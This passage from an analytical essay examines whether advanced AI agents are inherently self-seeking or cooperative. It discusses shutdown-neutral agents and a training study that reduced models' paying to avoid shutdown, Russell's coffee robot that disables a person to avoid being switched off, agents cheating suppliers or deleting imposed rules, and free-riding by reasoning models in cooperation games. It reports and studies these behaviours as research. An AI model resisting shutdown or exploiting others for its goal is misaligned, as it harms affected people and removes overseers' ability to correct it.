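An agent might have no use for extra power because it wants its reward soon. In the earlier example of a building with two corridors, the left-hand corridor was worth 0.5 on average and the right-hand one 0.75. Suppose the rooms on the right now take one step longer to reach. If γ is again the weight of a reward one step later, going right is worth 0.75γ, which is more than 0.5 only if γ is above two thirds. An agent with a γ of 0.6 values the right-hand corridor at 0.45 and goes left. If the rooms on the right take ten steps longer to reach instead of one, γ¹⁰ has to be above two thirds, so γ has to be above 0.96.

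The power-seeking theorems depend on the agent's patience in the same way. Thorstad explains that Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents avoiding shutdown holds only if the agent discounts the future very little.

But impatience only prevents taking that needs time to pay off. If an agent can raise its reward from 0.5 to 0.7 right now by grabbing something from its neighbour, it will do so even with a γ of zero, because γ only discounts future rewards.

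Another kind of agent stops looking once it finds a plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Suppose a purchasing agent needs at least a 90% chance that its parts will arrive on time. An honest plan gives it a 92% chance, and a plan that cheats a supplier gives it 99%. A maximiser that cared only about punctuality would cheat, but a satisficer would accept either plan. If ten plans are acceptable, two of them hurt a supplier, and the satisficer picks one at random, it will hurt a supplier one time in five. That is hardly a tendency to exploit others, but it isn't cooperation either, because the agent gives up nothing it wanted when it picks an honest plan.

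The satisficer therefore fits neither description as long as honest plans are good enough. If the best honest plan has only an 85% chance of success, the agent will cheat every time, even though it is just as capable as before. Whether it lacks both tendencies depends on how demanding its task is.

### Agents without a preference about shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to remove one instrumental goal, survival, by changing the structure of an agent's preferences. His proposed agents have preferences between lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. He uses "prefers" to mean only that the agent would reliably choose one option over the other. If it would choose at random, it lacks a preference.

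These preferences are incomplete, which means that the agent can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after one of them improves. Thornley picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but he always picks mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a single score could not represent this, because both kinds of mint would have to score the same as pistachio, yet mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint. People can choose this way, so the preferences are at least possible.

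Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants only paperclips and must choose between allowing shutdown and resisting it. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to have a longer life.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short life | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a short life | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long life | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

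In this example, an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Whether its life is short or long, it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown, so it doesn't resist. The proof applies only if the agent has to give something up to resist, as it does here.

In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for producing such agents. They gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, smaller rewards for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. They then tested the models on 500 new problems in which a model could pay to make an early shutdown less likely. With training, the average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, the share of problems on which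 paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none.

These are large changes, but an agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never accept a lower score to influence its shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length of life, which differs slightly from what the researchers intended. And the models chose between labelled options in short written problems, which is very different from running a business for a year.

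Even a perfect version would be only a partial example of an agent with neither tendency. It would refute the claim that all advanced agents try to survive. But an agent that wants paperclips would still strip a village of its steel if doing so got it more paperclips whether its life was short or long. Thornley chose this goal to show that an agent with bad aims could still allow shutdown, not that it would treat people well. In the online discussion of Cullen and colleagues' results, a reply to a reader concedes that the preferences alone don't stop an agent from creating other agents to help it, but adds that exact copies would be just as neutral about shutdown and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

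### Systems that may not be agents

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by not building advanced agents. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of separate AI services. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits, and each would finish its task and stop. Separate services could even divide up the work of improving AI, so no single system would need a long-term goal of its own.

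In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it wouldn't pursue goals in the world. People could also use it to estimate the chance that another system's planned action would cause harm, and allow the action only if that chance was low enough. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, which was then still a research programme.

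If these systems work as intended, they are neither self-seeking nor cooperative, because they have no interests that could conflict with anyone else's. But for the same reason they aren't agents, so they can't be counterexamples to claims about all advanced agents. They may still show that great ability doesn't require agency, which would be good news.

Systems that are not agents can also become parts of one, as a language model does when other software carries out its plans. The combined system chooses actions to bring about an outcome, even if none of its parts does. The same difficulty arises when a buying program acts on the answers of Armstrong's oracle.

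Bengio's guard, which blocks any plan likely to hurt others, could be combined with an agent that wants low costs. The agent would seldom exploit anyone, but it would also have no reason to help anyone if doing so raised its costs. It would behave much like the warehouse agent, but without needing a wall. Whether its restraint counts as cooperation would depend on whether we consider the guard part of the agent.

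### Horns, elephants and coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. They say intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and reproduce but, like horns or claws, doesn't itself create a wish to dominate. They add that AI systems haven't been through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador also observe that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They take this as a sign that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

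This argument works as well against inherent cooperation as against inherent self-seeking. LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had evolved from elephants, we might think of intelligence as something that helps animals cooperate. But AI systems didn't evolve from any animal, so there is no more reason to expect them to inherit sociability than aggression. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of an intelligent entity that has no aims and sits idle. Language models complicate the argument because they learn from text written by people, who did evolve.

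The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that an AI system doesn't need an instinct to become dangerous. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a forum post, preserves the Facebook exchange. Russell describes a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1% and the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Its best plan is therefore to press the button, even without any hatred or love of power.

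LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. A penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button would be enough to deter the robot, since pressing it would then be worth 0.95, less than the 0.99 for not pressing it. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. If retaliation stopped the robot from delivering the coffee 2% of the time, pressing the button would be worth 0.98, also less than 0.99.

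Russell's calculation is correct, and so are the other two. His example refutes the view that an agent must have an instinct for survival before it will harm people to survive. It doesn't show that every capable agent will harm people, because the robot's goal gives people no weight and the robot loses nothing by pressing the button. Russell's better argument is about whether designers will get the objective right. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell pointed out that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, but skilled people had given that objective to a system that reached billions of users.

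LeCun took the same story as evidence that people notice such mistakes and correct them. Bengio worried that this becomes harder as systems grow more powerful, because the mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. They therefore disagree about how often people will build agents like the coffee robot, and how soon they will notice. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that none of the participants realised this. He thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best policy, or that agents will learn to seek it.

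Russell accepts that a capable agent could behave differently. He proposes designing systems that are unsure what people want and therefore avoid interfering with anything whose value is unclear to them. Such an agent would leave a great deal alone. If it did so to avoid doing something people might dislike, its restraint would be closer to cooperation than that of the warehouse agent, which would stay out of a desert just as strictly.

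### Whether such an agent would last

An agent with neither tendency might not stay that way for long, and competition could remove it even if it didn't change. In one of Cullen and colleagues' test environments, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets 4. An agent that is neutral about how long it lives presses the button half the time, so it averages 3. If the second coin were worth 40, the ordinary agent would get 40 and the neutral agent would average 21.

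Thorstad objects to Thornley's proposal for this reason, since there is no limit to the number of coins the agent can lose. With only two lengths of life, the neutral agent can lose at most half of the available coins, but few companies would accept even that if a rival's agent didn't have the same handicap. Thornley answers that the agent isn't making a mistake, because it doesn't prefer the longer game. That defends the agent's rationality, but the agent's owner may well prefer the longer game.

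Competition doesn't always favour taking from others, though, and biologists and AI researchers still disagree about where selection will lead. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that a recent paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* warned about AI systems that can evolve and challenged the more optimistic view he and Simon Friederich had defended. His own answer is that AI wants "nothing much".

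Self-modification is a different threat because the agent itself would make the change. By Omohundro's reasoning, the warehouse agent should protect its rule about staying inside if the rule is part of what it wants. If the rule is only an obstacle that somebody has imposed on its making more paperclips, it has a reason to remove the rule. Bostrom adds that an agent may discard part of its utility function if that part is likely to be worth less than the resources needed to store it. A rule about villages that the agent rarely encounters might be among the first parts it deletes. A satisficer could also change by handing its task to a maximiser, since that may be a good enough plan.

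Incomplete preferences seem especially fragile, since an agent that has them can sometimes make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. It might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that it could make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers think that doing so is irrational, but he points out that a designer only needs to know that an agent can do it. This shows that self-modification isn't inevitable, but agents might still change their preferences. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* lists the possibility that systems with some goal-directedness will become more goal-directed over time.

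Long tasks are the most direct reason not to build agents with short horizons. Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.9. A reward a year away then has practically no weight, so the agent is useless for a project that pays off in a year. For the reward to keep half its weight, γ has to be about 0.998. But an agent that patient would wait up to about 213 days for a reward of 0.75 rather than take 0.5 immediately. Developers who want an agent to care about next year's results therefore can't rely on impatience to stop it from gathering resources, and would have to limit it in some other way.

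### Possible, buildable and likely

An advanced agent with neither tendency is possible. The warehouse agent could be brilliant at planning, engineering and everything else that skilled people do, because a rule about where to act doesn't reduce its ability to think. If that rule seems artificial, imagine an equally capable agent that tosses a coin whenever its interests conflict with someone else's, so that it takes what it wants half the time and gives way the other half. Someone who denies that either agent is possible would have to explain why great ability must eventually make an agent abandon its rule. The arguments about self-modification are reasons to think that some agents might do so, but they don't apply to agents for which the rule is itself a final goal.

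It is less certain that anyone can build an agent with neither tendency. Developers can already make small models less inclined to avoid shutdown, but nobody in this debate has shown that training can remove both tendencies from an advanced agent. Much depends on whether what an agent learns in training carries over to new situations. Thorstad is fairly hopeful that it does. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one before, because it has learned what theft is. If he is right, an agent could also learn to leave other people's things alone in general. Learning this without also learning to care about the owners might be harder, since most of the human examples teach both.

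Companies probably won't build agents without either tendency by default. A purchasing agent that cheats at random is of little use to anyone, and customers who want long projects finished will pay for patience and persistence. These pressures favour agents that serve the people who pay for them, rather than agents that exploit everyone or make sacrifices for everyone. Such an agent may give way to its customer and bargain ruthlessly with a stranger, so an agent with both tendencies under different conditions seems much more likely than one with neither.

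## Working out what refuting one claim does for the other

An agent that is loyal to its customer and ruthless with strangers is an exception to both universal claims. Someone who notices only its loyalty might still reason like this:

1. Advanced agents are either inherently self-seeking or inherently cooperative.
2. They are not inherently self-seeking.
3. Therefore, they are inherently cooperative.

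The reasoning is valid, because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. But the first premise is false, because the two claims are contraries and can both be false.

### Repairing the inference

Refuting one claim establishes the other only if a separate argument rules out "no common tendency", the possibility that advanced agents are neither inherently self-seeking nor inherently cooperative. That argument would have to show that advanced agents are all alike in disposition, and that they aren't all like the warehouse agent, which neither takes from the villagers nor helps them. Showing that every agent must be either self-seeking or cooperative wouldn't be enough, since some could be self-seeking and others cooperative.

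The two purchasing agents show how hard it is to rule out the possibility that capable agents have no common tendency. They are equally capable, but one breaks its contract with the closing firm and the other keeps it. Ruling out that possibility requires explaining why one of them couldn't exist. If the explanation is that no capable agent would cheat the firm, it is already an argument for the cooperative claim, and refuting the self-seeking claim adds nothing to it.

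### Two calculations

Refuting one claim can still make the other more probable without proving it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the self-seeking claim, 0.2 to the cooperative claim and 0.3 to the possibility that agents have no common tendency. These add up to 1 because exactly one of the three must be true.

Now suppose she learns only that the self-seeking claim is false. The other two probabilities add up to 0.5, so she divides each by 0.5 to make them add up to 1. The cooperative claim rises to 0.4 and no common tendency to 0.6. Both have doubled, so the refutation supports the cooperative claim to some extent, but no common tendency is still one and a half times as probable.

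In practice, people learn that a claim is false from an argument, and the argument's premises may also count against other claims. To account for this with Bayes' rule, we estimate a likelihood for each possibility, the chance that the case for the refuting premise would look this strong if that possibility were true. We then multiply each starting probability by its likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 1.

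Suppose the refuting premise is that intelligence fixes no goals or dispositions. We could set the likelihoods at 0 for the self-seeking claim, 0.1 for the cooperative claim and 0.9 for no common tendency. Using 0 assumes that the self-seeking claim is completely refuted. The premise contradicts the cooperative claim too, but we use 0.1 there because the argument for the premise could look strong and still be mistaken. Multiplying the likelihoods by the prior probabilities gives 0, 0.02 and 0.27, which add up to 0.29. After rescaling, the probability of the cooperative claim has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.07, and the probability of no common tendency has risen to about 0.93.

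| What refutes the self-seeking claim | Likelihoods (self-seeking, cooperative, no common tendency) | Cooperative claim afterwards | No common tendency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Intelligence fixes no goals or dispositions | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Reasoning well makes every agent care about others | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The self-seeking claim is completely refuted in all three rows, yet the probability of the cooperative claim ranges from 0.07 to 0.86. With these starting probabilities, the cooperative claim becomes more probable only if its likelihood is more than three eighths of the likelihood for no common tendency. Readers told that one claim has been refuted should therefore check what else the refuting premise counts against.

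### Sorting the usual refutations

People usually use the orthogonality thesis to argue against the cooperative claim, but it is also evidence against the self-seeking claim. We can run the second calculation in reverse, with likelihoods of 0.1 for the self-seeking claim, 0 for the cooperative claim and 0.9 for no common tendency. The probability of the self-seeking claim then falls from 0.5 to about 0.16, even though the cooperative claim has been ruled out. Bostrom can accept both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence because he expects many agents to seek power but doesn't claim that every agent must.

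Thorstad's objection that agents may not pursue everything they would find useful removes a reason to believe the self-seeking claim without giving a reason to think it false. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish that agents will seek power to a catastrophic degree. Someone whose 0.5 for the self-seeking claim rested mainly on those arguments might lower it to 0.3. If nothing else changes, the cooperative claim rises to 0.28 and no common tendency to 0.42. However, the objection also weakens one of the main arguments for cooperation. Good relations with partners are useful to agents with all sorts of goals, but it doesn't follow that those agents will maintain them when cheating would serve their goals better.

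The same caution applies to criticism of the sceptics' arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers three arguments against worrying that AI could destroy humanity: that such talk distracts from present harms, that the real problem is human weakness, and that people will have many chances to prevent a catastrophe. It finds none of them compelling. Even if that is right, showing that the risk is real still requires a positive argument, and so does any claim about what agents are inherently like.

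The argument that cooperation is in an agent's interest relies on the premise that the agent is self-interested, so it doesn't refute the self-seeking claim. Under all three possibilities, we would expect an agent to honour its contracts while suppliers are watching closely. Seeing it do so is therefore almost equally likely under each, and should barely change anyone's mind.

Critics of the self-seeking claim also accuse its defenders of anthropomorphism, or treating machines as if they were human. This complaint is fair against anyone who assumes that an AI system must enjoy power because ambitious people do, and equally fair against anyone who assumes that it must feel sympathy because kind people do. It does not apply to Russell's coffee robot, which harms a person because of a calculation and has no feelings about it.

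A single counterexample refutes a claim about all agents but may not be evidence about most of them. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 90% or 50% of advanced agents are self-seeking. If she picks an agent at random and it isn't self-seeking, the chance that the figure is 50% rises to about 83%, because she was five times as likely to pick such an agent in that case. But if a critic sets out to build an agent that isn't self-seeking, he could succeed whichever figure is right. His agent would still refute the claim about all agents, but it shouldn't change her estimate of how many are self-seeking.

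### A taxonomy of reasons not to worry

The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists dozens of positions on which superintelligent AI wouldn't wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. One of them is "The Orthogonality Thesis is false, and AI will be benevolent by default." A hurried reader could think the second claim follows from the first.

Refuting the orthogonality thesis wouldn't show that advanced AI agents are inherently cooperative. The thesis is false if intelligence restricts an agent's goals in any substantial way, and the restriction might exclude kindness. A reader of the post made a similar point when he asked for an entry that denies the thesis without being so optimistic. He imagined that a capable AI system might have to grow up much as children do, with social drives, curiosity and playfulness, and so might be unlikely to devote itself to paperclips. But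 he thought raising it might be like bringing up babies from a parallel universe where another species had learned to talk. They could learn our language and still have drives that brought them into conflict with us.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a position that would fit this missing entry. It rejects the separation of intelligence from values because evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would turn the Earth into paperclips. But tigers and sheepdogs both have values in this sense, and a value that helps an organism survive can be good or bad for its neighbours.

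The taxonomy has a good defence, however. The post collects only positions that would remove the worry entirely, and denying the orthogonality thesis does so only if one adds that AI will be benevolent. The sentence therefore describes a view that some people hold and needn't be an inference. The post also has separate entries for the views that AI systems will have arbitrary goals that rarely harm anyone and that they will never pursue goals at all, so it doesn't treat benevolence as the only alternative to hostility.

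One entry tries to show why powerful agents would all be alike, which the repaired inference requires. It assumes many superintelligences that are too far apart to communicate but can predict one another's aims. Each does best by acting on the bargain they would all have struck, so they converge on a single morality. If this worked, it would be a serious argument against the view that there is no common tendency. It would still leave open what the bargain contains, and people might get little from it if they have nothing the other parties want.

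Another reader counted about 50 counterarguments, gave each a 1% chance of being true, and calculated a chance of about 39.5% that at least one is. That is correct if the counterarguments are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. But some of them conflict. An AI system can't be benevolent because intelligence rules out bad goals if its goals are arbitrary and just happen to be harmless. If no two of the 50 could be true together, the chance would be 50%, and if they were all true or all false together, it would be 1%. Refuting one may therefore make some of the others more likely and the rest less likely.

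### Sliding from possible to likely

Critics have complained that defenders of the orthogonality thesis change its meaning mid-argument. Defenders take it to mean that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible when they have to prove it. But they may take it to mean that there is a substantial chance of harmful goals, or even that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, when they want to show that AI is dangerous. If the two were unrelated, and only a tiny fraction of goals were safe for people, harmful AI would be almost certain.

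Each of these steps needs its own evidence. A kitchen of any size can be purple, but we can't infer from that how many large kitchens are purple. That depends on what colours people like and what the shops sell. In the same way, the goals of future AI systems depend on what developers try to build and how often they fail. Optimists can make the same mistake by arguing that a superintelligence could be kind and then planning as if it would be.

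A 2016 challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan shows how easily a reader can suspect such a slide. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a prominent writer on AI risk, asked which of four statements Caplan denied. In brief, they were:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AI systems are "not automatically nice".
2. An AI system needn't hate people to hurt them, because it may have a use for the atoms they are made of.
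3. AI systems may become much more capable, perhaps very quickly.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem, because AI systems aren't automatically nice, do harmful things by default and could become very powerful.

The critics would be right if the conclusion rested on the first statement alone, because "not automatically nice" is compatible with "nearly always nice". Adding the second statement still doesn't establish the conclusion, since it describes what an agent with careless goals would do, not how often people will build one.

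But Yudkowsky then gives further reasons to expect failure. He compares building a safe superintelligence to launching a rocket, because greater capability strains methods that worked well enough for weaker systems. He also compares it to sending a probe to Neptune, which nobody can fix if the part that receives corrections breaks. His third comparison is to cryptography, because if something goes wrong, an intelligent opponent may start looking for holes in the safety measures. He adds that the researchers who want to build such systems have little immediate incentive to take these problems seriously.

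These reasons are about likelihood, so a fair critic has to answer them too. But they concern how hard the engineering is and how engineers tend to behave, so they could all be good reasons without supporting the self-seeking claim. Yudkowsky also lists the ways he might be wrong. People might start to behave very differently, the problem might be much easier than it looks, or safety methods for weaker systems might carry over surprisingly well. He might also be wrong to reject moral internalism, roughly the view that recognising what is right is enough to motivate an agent. Only this last possibility would give much support to the cooperative claim.

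### Granting that AI isn't automatically nice

Replying in *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AI systems aren't automatically nice and accepted the statement about atoms. He rejected the conclusion and, at least in spirit, the idea of a rapid rise in capability. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice, and certainly not humanity.

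Caplan accepts that advanced AI agents aren't inherently cooperative but denies that this proves they're dangerous, and his logic is right. He says the argument for danger would instead need the premise that AI systems "have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He finds this plausible, but only because many governments will create such systems on purpose, and he doesn't think that is any scarier than the un-nice governments we already have.

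One of Caplan's readers objected that he had agreed too quickly with the statement about atoms, which seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous system by accident. His position would be inconsistent if the statement were about how common such systems will be, but one can agree that an AI system devoted to paperclips would be dangerous and still think that nobody is likely to build a powerful one. Yudkowsky saw this and asked whether Caplan thought that such a system would be harmless, that it would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody but a government would make one. These are the right questions because each answer requires different evidence.

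Another reader challenged the comparison with humanity, arguing that people are nice within their own groups because they depend on one another. A superintelligence that doesn't depend on us would lack that reason. If he is right, human history is a poor guide to how such a system would treat us. But the system may have other reasons to be nice, and lacking this one doesn't give it a reason to attack.

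Caplan later offered an argument for optimism. *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, his review of a film about a murderous household robot, predicts that AI systems will obey their owners because virtually all customers want obedience and manufacturers will design for it. He expects robots other than security, police and military ones to refuse an order to murder an enemy, because their makers will fear bad publicity. A critic of the self-seeking claim needs an independent argument like this to reach a hopeful conclusion. But it depends on what customers want, so it supports obedience as a default in commercial products, not as an inherent tendency. An obedient robot might also bargain ruthlessly for its owner, since customers have less reason to object when someone else is harmed.

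In 2026, Caplan still scoffed at the idea that AI will cause human extinction. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes his wager with Greg Colburn. Caplan has paid Colburn 250 dollars, and Colburn will pay back 500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still human beings on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, the deal favours Colburn only if the chance of extinction by then is above 50%. If Caplan won, that would be some evidence that he is right about extinction, but it wouldn't show that AI systems are cooperative. He would also win if they were thoroughly self-seeking but too weak to kill everyone, or if people caught them in time.

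### Who bears the burden of proof

Thorstad thinks that a strong claim needs an equally strong argument, and that governments that treat AI as a threat to humanity's existence should have one. By the same standard, someone who claims that every advanced agent is cooperative needs a strong argument. A critic who denies either claim without making another has much less to prove.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, try to turn the burden around. They ask sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, and consider four ways it could happen:

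- Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Extremely powerful systems emerge, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

Humanity survives if any one of these four works. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then about 6%. To bring it below 1%, each would need a chance of more than 68%. This illustrates why Cappelen and colleagues think an optimist has to be very confident to rule out any significant risk.

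Asking for survival stories is useful because it makes optimists say what they are relying on, but it is a poor way to settle what agents are like. Being unable to say how things will turn out well isn't a reason to think they will turn out badly. Most people couldn't say how their own next 50 years will turn out well. Cappelen and colleagues also start from the premise that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity unless their goals or our oversight prevent it. They argue that the systems' goals are likely to conflict with ours because resources are scarce and people will try to control AI. Those are circumstances, so the argument doesn't show that conflict is inherent.

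The burden of proof also depends on how strong the claim is. Tarsney argues that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident, before deploying an agent, that it won't. This conclusion needs much less proof than a prediction that the agent will seek power, but it is enough to answer a company that wants to skip testing on the grounds that its agent is surely safe.

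### Precaution without the self-seeking claim

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for precaution without mentioning what agents inherently want. It argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and that we shouldn't neglect a risk of that size. In the comments, the post's author stressed that giving something a credible chance, above 1%, is very different from saying it will happen. A critic still held that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that whoever makes them bears the burden of proof. The author's distinction reduces that burden, because a small chance takes less evidence to support than a prediction, but the 1% still needs some support.

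A precaution can be worth paying for even after the self-seeking claim has been completely refuted. Suppose we accept the second calculation, which put the probability that agents have no common tendency at about 0.93. If they have none, agents vary, and perhaps one in five of those that companies build would cheat suppliers whenever it was safe. A manufacturer's new purchasing agent then has about a 19% chance of being a cheat. If a cheating agent would cost the manufacturer 100 million dollars in lawsuits, and a test would catch half of all such agents in time, the test saves 9.3 million dollars on average and is well worth buying for 2 million. It would still be worth buying if only one agent in twenty were a cheat.

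The calculation also shows that a precaution could waste money if it rarely worked. If the test caught one cheating agent in a hundred, it would save less than 200,000 dollars on average. The same critic of the forum post argued that most AI safety research has this problem because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. This objection is better than the one about the burden of proof because it could be right even if the danger is real. It applies less to testing a purchasing agent that the manufacturer has already built.

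Some dangers don't require any agent to seek power. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover by AI with a slow build-up of damage to economic and political systems, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. In a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares the slow kind to a financial crisis. Banks that depend on one another gradually become more fragile without anyone noticing or correcting it, and no single powerful bank causes the crisis. Central banks now run stress tests to find such weaknesses, and Vredenburgh wants similar ways of measuring how vulnerable our institutions are to AI.

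She also warns that a general rule in favour of precaution may not be enough for a government to decide what to do. Suppose each new AI system brings large benefits and adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers one system at a time might reasonably approve each of them. If the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe after a hundred approvals is about 9.5%, which the same regulator might never have accepted in a single decision.

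## Reading cooperation experiments with language models

Since at least 2023, researchers have studied how AI agents handle conflicts of interest by having language models play games, often social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Results published since early 2025 have encouraged the view that smarter models are more selfish. Whether the results support that view depends on what each experiment measured.

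### What a public goods game measures

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a simple version of the public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each, and each decides whether to keep them or contribute them to a group project. The project doubles all contributions and splits the total evenly. A contribution of 100 points becomes 200, and every player, including the contributor, gets 50. Contributing therefore leaves a player 50 points worse off and each of the other three 50 points better off.

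| Other players who contribute | Points if the player keeps | Points if the player contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 250 | 200 |

A player always earns 50 points more by keeping than by contributing, yet four players who all contribute get 200 each, while four who all keep get only 100. A player who contributes in a single game with strangers gives up 50 points for their sake, which fits the working definition of cooperation. If the same group plays many rounds, a player may instead contribute to gain the others' goodwill for later rounds.

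Keeping points is harder to classify. A player who keeps its points while the others contribute is free-riding, because it gets 150 points from their contributions and gives nothing back. But players can't take points that others have decided to keep. Li and Shirado draw a similar distinction about OpenAI's o1, which in their view stops helping other players but doesn't attack them. Games like this can show that a model isn't cooperative, but they are a weak test of whether it is self-seeking.

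It is also unclear what points mean to a language model, which can't spend them. A person who gives away 50 points in a paid experiment goes home with less money, whereas a model that does the same shows only how it acts when told it has points.

### Models that give less when they reason

In a study published in February 2025, Li and Shirado compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. They tested four pairs, each from one developer, and ran every game 100 times with each model. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can keep 100 points or give its partner 200, and a dictator game, in which the model alone decides how many of its 100 points to give a partner that has none.

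| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: times cooperated | Public goods game: times contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

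Every figure falls when the model reasons, but the differences between developers are just as striking. Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without it. The dictator game is closest to the purchasing agent's deal with the closing firm because the partner can't retaliate. A player that cared only about its own points would give nothing, yet the reasoning models gave away 28% to 42% on average.

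The two models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the number of reasoning steps within a single model. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly. Its rate fell by about 60% when it wrote out five or six steps first, and was 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one trial, its last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt had given it no goal.

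This is good evidence that reasoning changed GPT-4o's answer to this question. It is weaker evidence about a general disposition, because 100 trials with one prompt show precisely how a model responds to that prompt but not how it would respond to another.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. The two models also influenced each other, with GPT-4o contributing less as the rounds went on and o1 contributing more. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate fell from about 58% to below 50%.

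### Free-riding when players can punish it

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer public goods game, run between January and March 2025. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them out. The copies also chose between two groups. In one, members could spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

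Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens on average, slightly more than people had in an earlier experiment with a similar design, and was the only model above 90%. The other three models without special reasoning training, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, contributed between 69% and 74%. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 27% and o1-preview 46%. None of the four models without reasoning training ever contributed a quarter of its tokens or less, but o1-mini did so 69% of the time.

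The results for o3-mini don't fit so well with the idea that reasoning makes models contribute less. OpenAI lets users choose how much this model reasons, and its contributions rose from 46% of its tokens at the low setting to 55% at medium and 63% at high. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the high setting, against five for most models, and in that run o3-mini swung between contributing a lot and free-riding.

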